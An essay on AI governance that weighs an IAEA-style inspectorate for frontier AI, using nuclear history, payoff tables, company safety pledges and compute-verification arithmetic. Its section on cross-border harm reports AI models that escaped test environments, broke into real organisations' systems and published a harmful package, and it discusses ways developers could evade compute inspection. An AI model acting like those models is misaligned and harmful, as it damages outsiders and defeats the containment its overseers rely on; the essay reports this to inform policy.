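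He expects inspection to work best where interests coincide. Almost nobody wants an AI system to escape human control or help a terrorist make a biological weapon, so governments might agree on minimum safety standards and let an agency audit the largest projects against them. Each government could then be confident that its rivals were meeting those standards. But shared standards don't settle how to deal with a state that believes it will be safer if it breaks them, or with a danger they don't cover.

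Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure Iran's enrichment, but they could not readily tell whether its leaders had decided to build a bomb, and American and Israeli officials apparently disagreed on whether they had. He expects something similar in AI. An agency might keep track of the ten largest data centres but not the largest thousand. It might also fail to notice that a company had switched off a safety feature because it was slowing work on automating AI research.

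The last mile is harder to monitor when it can be covered quickly. Breakout time is how long a state would need to get a weapon after deciding to build one, and the 2015 deal aimed to keep it at around a year for Iran. Uranium enriched to 60% has had about 99% of the enrichment work that weapons-grade uranium needs, so a state that holds enough of it can finish the job quickly. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes in AI could take hours or even seconds, though he allows the worst might take months. If they take seconds, an inspectorate that reports to a quarterly board meeting would be too slow to stop them. He suggests trusted AI auditors might monitor this last mile, but he doesn't know how well that would work.

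Brundage's conclusion is sound, but Iran is a less clear test of it than he suggests. Inspectors were well short of full access, having lost their powers under the Additional Protocol and their access to the centrifuge workshops more than four years before the strikes. They lost both in the dispute that followed the American withdrawal from the 2015 deal. This supports Brundage in a different way, because it shows that an agency's access can disappear when the political bargain behind it does. He thinks it plausible that the deal, had it survived, could have prevented the crisis.

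### The states that inspection leaves out

The five recognised nuclear-weapon states, which the NPT exempts from safeguards, have each signed a voluntary agreement with the IAEA. The state lists civil plants it is willing to open, the agency chooses a few to inspect, and the state can later take a plant off the list. Weapons sites stay closed to inspectors. President Johnson made the American offer in 1967, largely because West Germany and other allies feared that inspections would burden their nuclear industries and spare their American competitors. The offer put no limit on the American arsenal. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT and accept inspections only at particular plants.

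The exemption made some sense for a treaty meant to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons, but it would defeat the purpose of inspecting AI. The leading frontier developers are mostly American, their strongest foreign rivals are Chinese, and the United States and China are both among the five exempt countries. If the most capable models pose the greatest danger, inspectors who need an invitation to enter an American or Chinese data centre would mostly be checking less dangerous projects.

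Great powers have accepted compulsory inspection from each other. Under a 1987 treaty banning a class of missiles, American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory and Soviet inspectors lived outside one in Utah. Each government used its own inspectors instead of an international agency's. The treaty is a closer precedent for AI than IAEA safeguards are, but it offers less independence because each inspector works for a rival government.

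### Money, votes and a candidate for higher office

The IAEA takes no orders from nuclear companies, but it depends on a few governments for funding. The United States pays about a quarter of the agency's regular budget and has used this as leverage. In 1982, after the General Conference rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation, the United States walked out and withheld its payments for several months, until the agency confirmed that Israel was still a full member. An AI agency would need funding for a large technical staff, and its largest funders might well be the two countries it most needed to inspect.

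The United States co-sponsored the September 2026 board resolution against Iran while the two countries were at war. Russia had opposed a new resolution the previous November, telling the board that Grossi's report contained nothing that amounted to a request for one (Russian Federation, 2025). Russia disputed what the board should do but did not challenge the inspectors' measurements, so governments can still accept the same facts when they disagree about the response.

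In 2026 critics also questioned Grossi's own independence. Argentina had nominated him for UN Secretary-General the previous November. The General Assembly had asked candidates who held UN posts to consider suspending their work to avoid conflicts of interest. PassBlue's *Grossi Holds On to His IAEA Job While Running for UN Boss* reports that Grossi replied that he had considered it and would stay. Rebeca Grynspan, a rival candidate, announced she would step down as head of the UN's trade agency.

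Any permanent member of the Security Council can veto a candidate for Secretary-General, and the IAEA deals with all five on sensitive matters. A former senior UN official told PassBlue that Russia could use its veto to make Grossi go easy on it over the Russian-held Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine. Ezequiel Jiménez Martínez, a specialist in international law, thought Grossi would at least avoid angering the United States. Sam Daws, who once worked in the office of UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, defended Grossi as a neutral and steady international civil servant.

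None of these critics identified a finding that Grossi had changed. He still had a conflict of interest, because readers of IAEA reports could no longer rule out that the campaign had influenced the reports' tone. Grossi seems unlikely to get the job. In the Council's tenth straw poll, on 30 November, he had seven votes in favour and eight against, including three from permanent members, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). Grynspan led with eleven in favour, but two permanent members opposed her, and by 4 December the Council had not chosen anyone. An AI agency could avoid this problem by barring its head from seeking another international post while in office and for some years afterwards.

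### What inspection has achieved

South Africa is the best evidence that inspection can work. It secretly built six nuclear bombs, took them apart and joined the NPT in 1991, and President de Klerk revealed the programme two years later. The government invited inspectors to go anywhere. The inspectors compared years of operating records from the enrichment plant with the uranium that remained, questioned former staff and examined the shafts dug for a nuclear test. They found no sign that South Africa had kept any material back. They could do this work because the government wanted the world to believe it had disarmed. A developer that agreed to delete a dangerous model would find it harder to prove that it had done so, because inspectors cannot count the copies of a file as they count uranium.

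Trusted findings can be valuable even when governments ignore them. In March 2003 the agency told the Security Council that it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded that month anyway, and American investigators later confirmed that the inspectors had been right. Other governments had known before the invasion that the nuclear case for war was weak. Negotiators need such findings too. Grossi advised on verification at the talks between the United States and Iran in February 2026. In IAEA (2026), a speech to the board that June, he argued that no agreement would hold without the agency's checks.

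Wasil expects compliance with any agreement to vary with politics. That matters less if an AI treaty only has to give safety researchers more time. Some of the failures look better by that standard. The North Korean freeze held back plutonium production for eight years, and the 2015 deal restrained Iran for several. It is unknown whether eight years would be enough for AI safety research.

Nine states have nuclear weapons today. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. Inspection probably helped keep the number down, but many governments also had an American promise of protection, gave up their plans under American pressure, or decided that a bomb would cost too much.

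Nobody can say how many weapons programmes inspection deterred, because a government that gave up the idea of building a bomb for fear of being caught has little reason to say so. Even when outsiders know about a programme, it can be impossible to tell why it ended. The IAEA and Western governments believe that Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003. That year, inspectors began examining Iran's secret nuclear work and the United States invaded neighbouring Iraq, and either could have led Iran to stop.

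## The argument that companies cannot be left to control advanced AI themselves

Nuclear inspection is worth copying for AI only if simpler measures would fail. The case that they would fail can be set out in five premises:

1. Loss of control or misuse of advanced AI could harm people far beyond the developer's own country.
2. Competition gives each developer reason to take more risk than it would choose alone.
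3. Developers can drop the voluntary commitments they make.
4. One state's law does not bind developers elsewhere.
5. Only an agreement between states, checked by a body independent of the companies, repairs the problems in 2 to 4.

If all five claims are true, human control of advanced AI needs a treaty body. The first four hold up fairly well, but the fifth is much harder to defend because of the word "only".

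### Premise 1: the harm could cross borders

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nine days later Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and it afterwards found a fourth case. In each case, a version of its model Claude was doing a hacking exercise. Claude's instructions said that it had no internet access, but it did because someone had set up the test environment wrongly. The models got into the systems of real organisations. One model published a harmful package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it.

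Anthropic at first described these cases as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that reading. Its researchers had rerun parts of the episodes with altered evidence and concluded that the models had explained away signs that their targets were real and had pursued the exercise recklessly. The models stuck to the task, and the researchers found no attempt to hide anything. But the company's tests before release had not predicted behaviour this serious. In a reconstruction of the worst case, the original model was willing to do severe harm about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%.

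The UK AI Security Institute also recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its own tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

A sceptic can reply that these were ordinary security failures. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, an article for the security company Sophos, calls the OpenAI breach more of a containment story than an attacker story, and thinks how such episodes end still depends on long-established security practice. Anthropic agrees that its own incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly cut off from the internet. The damage was also small, and criminals have hacked computers across borders for decades without governments setting up an inspectorate.

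But the developer and its contractor made the mistake, and strangers with no say in the test bore the consequences. Better containment would protect those strangers only if every developer had it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This forecast comes from a man whose company sells such models. The incidents show that harm can reach outsiders, but not that it could be catastrophic. For that, the premise depends on forecasts like Amodei's and on the danger of misuse. If a model helped someone make a contagious biological weapon, for example, the disease would spread beyond the country that licensed the model.

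### Premise 2: competition rewards risk

Suppose that two developers, A and B, can each be cautious or fast. If they choose the same speed, they split a market worth 100 equally. If only one is fast, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Each developer that goes fast also creates a 10% chance of an accident that would cost both companies 200 in lost customers and emergency restrictions, which takes 20 off what each can expect to earn. The numbers are invented, but they show how the problem works:

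| | B is cautious | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 0, B gets 60 |
| **A is fast** | A gets 60, B gets 0 | A gets 10, B gets 10 |

Each developer earns 10 more by going fast, whatever the other does. So both go fast and earn 10 each, although they would each have earned 50 if both had been cautious. The table leaves out the harm to everyone else, which the developers can ignore unless the law makes them pay for it.

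A shared rule changes the choice only if a developer expects to lose more than 10 by breaking it. If the penalty is 40, an inspector's chance of catching the offender must be better than one in four. If the chance is only one in ten, the penalty must be more than 100. An agreement with no inspector or no penalty does not change any number in the table.

The table assumes that caution wins no business, and some companies dispute this. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "race to the top" in which companies compete to be the safest. He asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If a reputation for caution were worth more than 10, both developers in the table would be cautious without any rule.

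Companies have also slowed down on their own. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened security, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It had already slowed the release of its Astra model because of the model's hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had slowed a release for this reason before.

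These are real counterexamples, but the people behind them don't think they are enough. Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and now wants laws that limit how fast companies can advance. At a briefing on OpenAI's pause, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked for tools to coordinate such slowdowns "across labs and across countries" (Fortune, 2026). A two-week pause is also a fairly small sacrifice. The 20% of extra compute that OpenAI expects to use for monitoring is a lasting one, and a rival that skipped the monitoring could use the same compute to build a better model.

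Rivals may also disagree about when to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said its most capable models would not need one if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Both judgements may have been right, because their models differed, but each company was judging its own case. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. A leading company can have both selfish and good reasons to want everyone to slow down.

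### Premise 3: companies can take back their promises

Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy set levels of capability and the protections each would require. Anthropic committed to pause developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. It dropped this promise on 24 February 2026.

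Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, it often couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials finished only after more powerful models were available. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the US government had done little about safety. Third, the strictest protections might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND judged in a report that nobody could yet secure model weights against the most capable state hackers, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

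An executive was blunter, telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. Developer A in the table reasons the same way.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Under it, Anthropic also publishes safety goals, which it calls nonbinding and grades itself on, and a risk report every three to six months, which outsiders review in some circumstances. Anthropic issued three more versions of the policy by the end of May. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments.

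Anthropic can fairly say that its old policy did some good while it lasted. The policy pushed the company to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later drew on them. But these laws, as Anthropic describes them, require developers to write and publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and developers can still choose much of what goes into that plan.

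A more awkward objection is that governments take back their promises too. North Korea left the NPT, and the United States left the Iran nuclear deal. But a treaty makes leaving harder. The NPT's notice period gives other states some time to react, whereas Anthropic announced its new policy on the day it took effect. So a treaty body would reduce this problem but not remove it. It would not help with the first of Anthropic's reasons, because if a company's own scientists cannot tell whether a model has crossed a line, an inspector with less access is unlikely to do better.

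### What OpenAI promised in November 2026

Altman and Brockman made a larger promise on 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they would rather go without superintelligence than give up human control over the future to get it, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment, as Constantin reports. They also proposed two principles for the industry: there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and developers should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each new capability threshold.

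The commitment is weaker than it sounds because it states a preference between two outcomes and would stop OpenAI only if OpenAI itself concluded that it was about to give up human control. Altman and Brockman name no event that would show an outsider that the company had reached that point. Anthropic's old promise was at least tied to thresholds, though these turned out to be vague.

The two principles describe what the whole industry should do. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and basing the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do. It doesn't say where that threshold should be, who would check that developers respected it, or what would happen to those that didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the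 future*, calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

This criticism is a little harsh, because the second principle would be a demanding standard if someone enforced it. Developers would have to prove that a step was safe before taking it. Without enforcement, one developer could quietly pass a threshold too early, and its rivals might learn of it only if the developer published its scores or an employee talked. They could then complain or pass the threshold too, and if they passed it, everyone would be going fast again.

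OpenAI's own argument points towards an outside checker. The company says that shared rules are necessary so that cautious developers don't fall behind, and that its pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". A developer that kept to a limit while others secretly broke it would also fall behind. In 2023 OpenAI had proposed an agency with powers to inspect and called for strong public oversight of the most powerful systems, though it admitted that it didn't know how to let people around the world set the bounds for them. It may still expect governments to fill the gap. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September, called for common measurements, incident reporting and a mechanism to make national and international standards fit together. The company presents the November post as a starting point, and it should be judged as one.

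### Premise 4: national law stops at the border

A government could replace these promises with law, but only for the developers it can reach. Suppose A and B are in different countries and only A's government punishes recklessness, with an expected penalty of 15. If B goes fast, A would now lose 5 by going fast and break even by being cautious, so it chooses caution. B is free to go fast and earns 60. The law still does some good, because only one developer is now risking an accident instead of two. But A's government has given the market to a foreign rival, and its citizens are still exposed to the rival's accidents. Many governments would refuse to accept that outcome.

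National laws can reach further than this example suggests. The EU's AI Act covers companies anywhere that offer their models in the EU, and the United States restricts the export of advanced chips. Only a few companies can build frontier models, and most of them want American and European customers, so the governments of two or three large markets might be able to set rules for nearly all of them.

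That works for developers who want to sell in those markets, but not for a military laboratory or a company that keeps its best model for its own use and does business elsewhere. Export controls can limit how much compute a foreign developer has, but they don't make the developer use it safely.

Amodei recognises this difficulty. His plan starts with outside evaluators working inside each company, moves on to common standards and speed limits among democracies, and then seeks agreement with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". The Toda Peace Institute answers that if the risks are as large as he describes, governance can't be limited to a coalition of democracies. It wants a process at the UN General Assembly, and a body with wider legitimacy that could certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. The institute is right that a democratic coalition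 would leave a gap, but it would take a separate argument to show that such a body could close it.

### Premise 5: the weakest step

Liability could change the choice in the table without any inspector. If a court made a reckless developer pay outsiders more than 100 after an accident, the 10% risk would cost it more than 10 on average, and caution would become the better choice. Developers would then have a reason to look for dangers that no regulator had thought of. But a company can't pay more than it has, so once an accident is large enough to bankrupt it, its owners lose nothing more if the accident is ten times worse. Victims abroad might also struggle to collect, or to prove whose model had harmed them.

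Compulsory insurance would help with the bankruptcy problem, and an insurer would charge careless developers more if it could identify them. Telling them apart requires access to the companies and a record of past accidents, and AI has had few accidents. Nuclear power ran into a similar difficulty when insurers would not cover the worst case, so in 1957 the United States capped reactor operators' liability.

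National licensing deals with the danger before an accident happens. Amodei's November essay outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside the companies. It would also control the pace of frontier development, with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. A well-funded national regulator could enforce all this at home. That would resolve premise 3 for domestic companies, which can't rewrite the law as they can their own policies, but the foreign developer in premise 4 would still be out of reach.

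Agreed industry standards could spread across borders more easily, since companies can adopt them without waiting for a treaty. OpenAI has called for frontier labs to agree on safety principles and share what they learn. But rivals that agree to slow down together may break competition law, and Amodei accepts that some useful kinds of coordination would need government support. An industry-funded standards body would also lack legal independence.

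None of these measures would solve the whole problem alone, but a combination might. If the United States and China, where the leading developers are, each licensed their own companies strictly, the world would get most of the benefit of a treaty without one. Whether they would depends on what each government wants.

Suppose a government would gain 30 by racing against a cautious rival and lose 45 by staying cautious while the rival raced. Racing also adds 35 to its own expected losses from accidents. If the government knows the rival is being cautious, it holds back, because the added accident losses exceed the gain. If it believes the rival is racing, it races too, because falling behind would be worse than the added accident losses. Two governments in this position could both want restraint and still race because each suspects the other of racing. An inspectorate could solve their problem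 by giving each side reliable information about the other, even if, like the IAEA, it had no power to punish anyone.

The result depends on the numbers assumed. If both governments fear an accident enough, each will restrain its companies whatever the other does, and they don't need a treaty. If each government wants to win more than it fears an accident, an inspector's report won't stop either of them unless other states impose penalties. The treaty body matters most between these extremes, and nobody knows whether the United States and China are in that middle range.

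Even there, the two governments need only a way to check on each other that both trust, which is less than premise 5 claims. American and Soviet inspectors watched each other's missile factories without an international agency. An independent body would have one clear advantage, that other countries could rely on it too. By premise 1, they would share the harm, and most could never send their own inspectors to California or Beijing.

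Inspection also has drawbacks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes halting work on superintelligence until developers can do it safely, concedes that verification could leak sensitive information and that the agreement would give up the American lead. Governments don't have to accept those drawbacks yet. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* suggests funding technology now that would let rivals verify an agreement, so that they can choose to make one later.

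### Putting resilience first

All five premises are about restraining developers. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that this debate gives too little attention to the rest of society. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to be transformative, but they think people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology and so set the pace of its effects. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, a treaty body that watched only the largest developers would miss many of the people able to do harm.

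They therefore want many kinds of defence besides making models behave well. They think the most neglected is resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, which "must become central". They also want serious reform of institutions. For example, if AI speeds up the discovery of drugs, clinical trials will be the slow part, so regulators should be asking how to test drugs faster and more efficiently. They say slowing down can gain valuable time, but they object to making it the main defence, as some of the industry's strongest critics do, and to protecting existing arrangements for their own sake.

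Resilience has the practical advantage that a government can work on it without anyone else's consent. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), for example, proposes a resilience agenda for American critical infrastructure, where it finds that organisations are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks. A power company that can run its grid by hand when an AI system fails is safer whether the failure began at home or abroad.

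The argument is weaker for the worst cases in premise 1. A country can restore a hacked database from a backup, but it can't undo the deaths from an engineered disease, and it might get no chance to recover from a permanent loss of control. Poorer countries may be unable to afford the defences, so they would depend more on other countries' restraint. Resilience could also make developers less careful, because they would lose less in an accident. In the payoff table, if better defences halved the companies' loss from an accident, from 200 to 100, the extra amount each earns by going fast would rise from 10 to 20.

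## What AI inspectors could measure

Any limit on AI development needs a quantity that inspectors can check. Nuclear inspectors check fissile material, meaning plutonium and enriched uranium. Few plants can make it, it gives off radiation, and inspectors can weigh it. As Afina and Lewis stress, nobody can build a nuclear weapon without it, so an agency that has accounted for a country's material knows roughly how many bombs the country could make.

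AI has no single ingredient like this. The closest equivalents are the chips in data centres, the compute used in a training run, the weights it produces, and the abilities of the finished model. Chips are the easiest of these to count, while abilities, which are what people worry about, are the hardest to measure.

### The case against the comparison

Within weeks of OpenAI's 2023 proposal, Stewart (2023) objected in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* that everyone can see how nuclear weapons might destroy the world, but nobody had yet established a credible path by which AI could. He thinks states act together only once they agree that a threat is real and what it is. According to Hatz, he also objected that AI is digital and hard to detect, and that non-state actors do much of the work. Afina and Lewis likewise saw no hard scientific evidence of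 a catastrophic risk, and thought that fear of one was distracting people from harms already under way. They would prefer something like the approval process for medicines, plus an international body that gathers evidence as the IPCC does for climate change.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, replies to three objections: that states dispute the risks, that AI is intangible, and that the IAEA failed. On the first, he finds that the leading states largely agree that frontier AI could threaten national security. He accepts that scientists have not settled how large the danger is, but expects testing by national AI institutes to supply the evidence. The institutes have since tested many models, and the break-ins of July 2026 added evidence of another kind. But Stewart's point still has force, because tests show what today's models can do and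 the dispute is mostly about later ones.

Belfield has a stronger answer to the objection that AI is intangible. He says that training a model is a tangible process, even though the trained model is not. If past trends continue, a training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 did. An inspector could hardly overlook such a run, because it would need tens of millions of chips like Nvidia's H100 and about 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. The supply of chips is also very concentrated. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, compared with 6 to 59 for each of the goods that nuclear exporters jointly control.

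Belfield's plan assumes that better AI will keep needing more compute. He concedes that the plan becomes much less attractive if algorithms improve enough or developers learn to spread training over many small sites.

Watson, writing for the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, claims that the IAEA model has "already failed". Belfield replies that most assessments call the agency remarkably successful. Afina and Lewis agree with him, though they reject the model for AI. All of them could be right about the IAEA, but its record doesn't show whether AI has anything inspectors could count. The problems in Iraq, North Korea and Syria were hidden sites and governments that didn't act.

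Hatz argues instead that a comparison can be useful even when the two things differ a lot. Across the 43 works in the review, researchers used nuclear history to borrow concepts such as deterrence, to learn what to avoid, and to take bold options seriously. None of these uses requires AI to resemble uranium closely. Researchers can also learn from finding out why a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI. For example, researchers who saw that inspectors can't check software the way they check uranium turned to hardware instead. Some of them then found that comparing chips to uranium has limits too, because chips aren't radioactive and nuclear material has no equivalent of publishing a model's weights.

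This is true, but almost any comparison teaches something if its failures count as lessons. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) warns that the nuclear comparison inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. Those expectations could do real damage if negotiators assumed that counting chips would be as conclusive as counting fuel assemblies.

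### Which IAEA tools carry over

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines the parts of the IAEA model rather than debating the whole, listing 24 tools that the agency uses to evaluate states and asking whether each could have an equivalent for AI. The paper discusses three of them at length.

The measure closest to material accounting is the physical inventory listing, a complete list of the nuclear material in a plant. For AI, a data centre's operator would list its chips, servers, memory, networking and cooling equipment, and send the list to an agency in confidence. Krawec rates the feasibility of this as low because, although operators know what they own, no agency exists that could demand the list. A treaty would create such an agency, so the low rating is not an argument against a treaty.

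Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. States already tell the IAEA about some uranium ore trade that they don't have to declare. AI developers publish system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and risks, and they could add misuse cases and detailed results from attempts to break a model's protections. A database of public information gets the highest rating. The IAEA's database collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day. Software ranks them by relevance, and analysts spend five minutes to an hour a day tidying up the results. Researchers could build a similar database for AI now without permission from any company or government.

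The tools that are easiest to copy reveal the least about a developer with something to hide. Voluntary reports contain only what the company chose to include, and a database of public information cannot include a project that nobody has mentioned in public. Krawec responds that the IAEA gets its confidence from comparing several sources. If shipping records showed 50,000 chips going to a site whose owner had declared 20,000, neither figure would prove anything alone, but the agency would have good reason to ask about the difference.

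### What the hardware can reveal

Inspectors who want more than declarations would need instruments. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorts 20 hardware measures into four levels: usable now, near-term (needing only engineering), needing research (plausible, but without a working prototype), and speculative. These are the ones that matter most to an inspector:

| What inspectors want to know | Tool | Readiness | Main weakness |
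|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a large data centre exists | Electricity records | Now, for rough detection | Climate models and other heavy computing look similar |
| Which chips are inside | Visits | Now | Slow, with no view between visits |
| Who owns each chip | Registry that starts at the factory | Near-term | Chips can cross borders unnoticed |
| Where a chip is | Timed signals | Near-term | A determined state might fake the reply |
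| What kind of work chips are doing | Software that recognises training | Now, if the operator cooperates | Nobody has tested it properly against deception |
| How many operations a chip has done | Meter on the chip | Needs research | No working prototype |
| How a developer trained a model | Replaying parts of the run | Needs research | Not yet provably secure |
| Whether every government approved a run | Shared cryptographic keys | Speculative | No prototype or agreed way to hold the keys |

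Timed signals can show how far away a chip could be, because nothing travels faster than light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. If the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 750 km away. An owner can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip look farther away. To make it look closer, the owner would have to extract the key and reply from somewhere closer to the server. Ansari reports an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

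Software that recognises training from power use and network traffic has been right 95% of the time in cooperative conditions, but if undeclared training runs are rare, most of its alarms would be false. Suppose a cloud company runs 1,000 large jobs, of which ten are undeclared training runs, and the software misses 5% of those runs and wrongly flags 5% of the other jobs. It would catch nine or ten of the runs and also flag about 50 other jobs. Inspectors could follow up all 60 or so alarms, but for each one they would have to ask a customer what it was computing.

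Replaying part of a training run would give stronger evidence. The developer saves copies of the weights at intervals and records which data it used in between. An inspector picks one of these intervals at random, repeats the training on a computer that both sides trust, and checks whether the result matches the next saved copy. If it does, the developer probably trained the model as it said. To rule out a second, undeclared run, inspectors would also have to account for every chip's time.

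Ansari finds that a national regulator could manage with tools that mostly exist, while the tools a treaty needs most, such as on-chip meters and proof of how a model was trained, are the least ready. Meters might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If chipmakers started today, that would put widespread use between 2032 and the end of 2034. Governments can impose such features only while a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, and Ansari guesses that this could end as early as 2032 or as late as 2036, so the meters might arrive too late. These assessments are one author's reading of published work, and chipmakers or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in private.

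Like IAEA seals, the instruments don't have to be unbreakable. A state with a good laboratory could alter a few chips, but altering thousands one by one would be prohibitively expensive and might leave marks an inspector could find. Ansari is more worried about sabotage at the factory, which could put the same hidden flaw into every chip in a production run.

Inspectors could visit sites without new technology. An agency could start by counting chips at declared sites and comparing the totals with factory and customs records. It would then know roughly how much computing each country could do, but not what the computing was for.

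### The arithmetic of a training run

Some rules already use the number of operations in a training run as a proxy for danger. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and Belfield gives 10²⁶ as an emerging standard for extra scrutiny. The time a run takes is

time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per chip per second)

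An H100 can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in practice, well below its advertised maximum, because chips spend some time waiting for data. A run of 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 such chips takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

| Size of run | On 10,000 chips | On 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ operations | 289 days | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ operations | Nearly 8 years | 289 days |

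An AI agency could use this to define its own significant quantity. About 8,000 of these chips running for a year can do 10²⁶ operations. They would fill 1,000 ordinary AI servers and draw about 12 megawatts, a tiny fraction of the 5 gigawatts in Belfield's example. Newer chips are faster, so the number of chips needed would fall with every generation, while the significant quantity for plutonium stays at 8 kg.

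Inspectors could also account for computing as they do for plutonium, by estimating how much a data centre could have done over the year and subtracting the work it declared. A site with 100,000 chips can do about 1.26 × 10²⁷ operations a year, so a secret run of 10²⁶ operations would take up 8% of its capacity. To notice it, inspectors would have to know the site's true output with an error well below 8%.

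Without meters on the chips, inspectors probably couldn't detect the secret run. The share of a chip's maximum speed that a developer gets depends on the model and on how well its engineers have tuned the software. It could easily be 30% for one run and 45% for another. If inspectors knew the average speed to within 10%, their estimate of the total computation would still be uncertain by 1.26 × 10²⁶ operations, more than the whole secret run. A developer could declare that a run had gone badly and use the spare time for something else. Inspectors face the same problem at large plutonium plants, where ordinary measurement error can hide several bombs' worth of material. The problem grows with the size of the site.

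This problem hasn't come up under current rules because regulators don't attempt the measurement. Ansari points out that the EU, the UK and the former US reporting order all rely on companies' self-reported figures, with no independent technical way to check them.

Developers can also divide a run between sites. Training one model in Ansari's survey took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, which a developer could in theory have disguised as 58 jobs of 10²² operations each on different clouds. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) on computers spread across continents, over ordinary internet connections. In one such project the computers exchanged results only once every 38 minutes, which makes the traffic hard to spot. These models are far smaller than frontier ones, and researchers don't know whether the method can scale to match them. If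 it can, a developer could split a run on 100,000 chips across 100 sites with 1,000 chips each, and an agency that watched only the ten largest data centres would miss it.

### What the count leaves out

Even a perfect count of operations would not reliably show how capable a model is, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Suppose the compute needed falls by two-thirds every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, or 32 days on 10,000 chips. In four years, it would need 36 days on 1,000 chips.

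To keep covering the same ability, the threshold would have to fall by two-thirds a year. One researcher whom Ansari cites warns that it would soon catch university projects and ordinary business software. But regulators are under pressure to raise the threshold, because frontier training runs have been doubling in size about every six months and more models cross any fixed line each year. Some experts have advised the EU to raise its threshold to 10²⁶. That would keep the workload manageable, but it would exempt models more capable than those the rule was written for.

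Counting training operations also leaves out the compute used after training. A model can do better on a hard problem if it uses more compute to reason for longer, or to make many attempts and keep the best. Two developers could train identical models and get quite different results because one has ten times as many chips to run copies of its model. A limit on chips would account for this difference where a limit on training would not, which is a good reason to count chips even if operations seem the more precise measure. Ansari finds that researchers have hardly begun to work out how to govern compute used after training.

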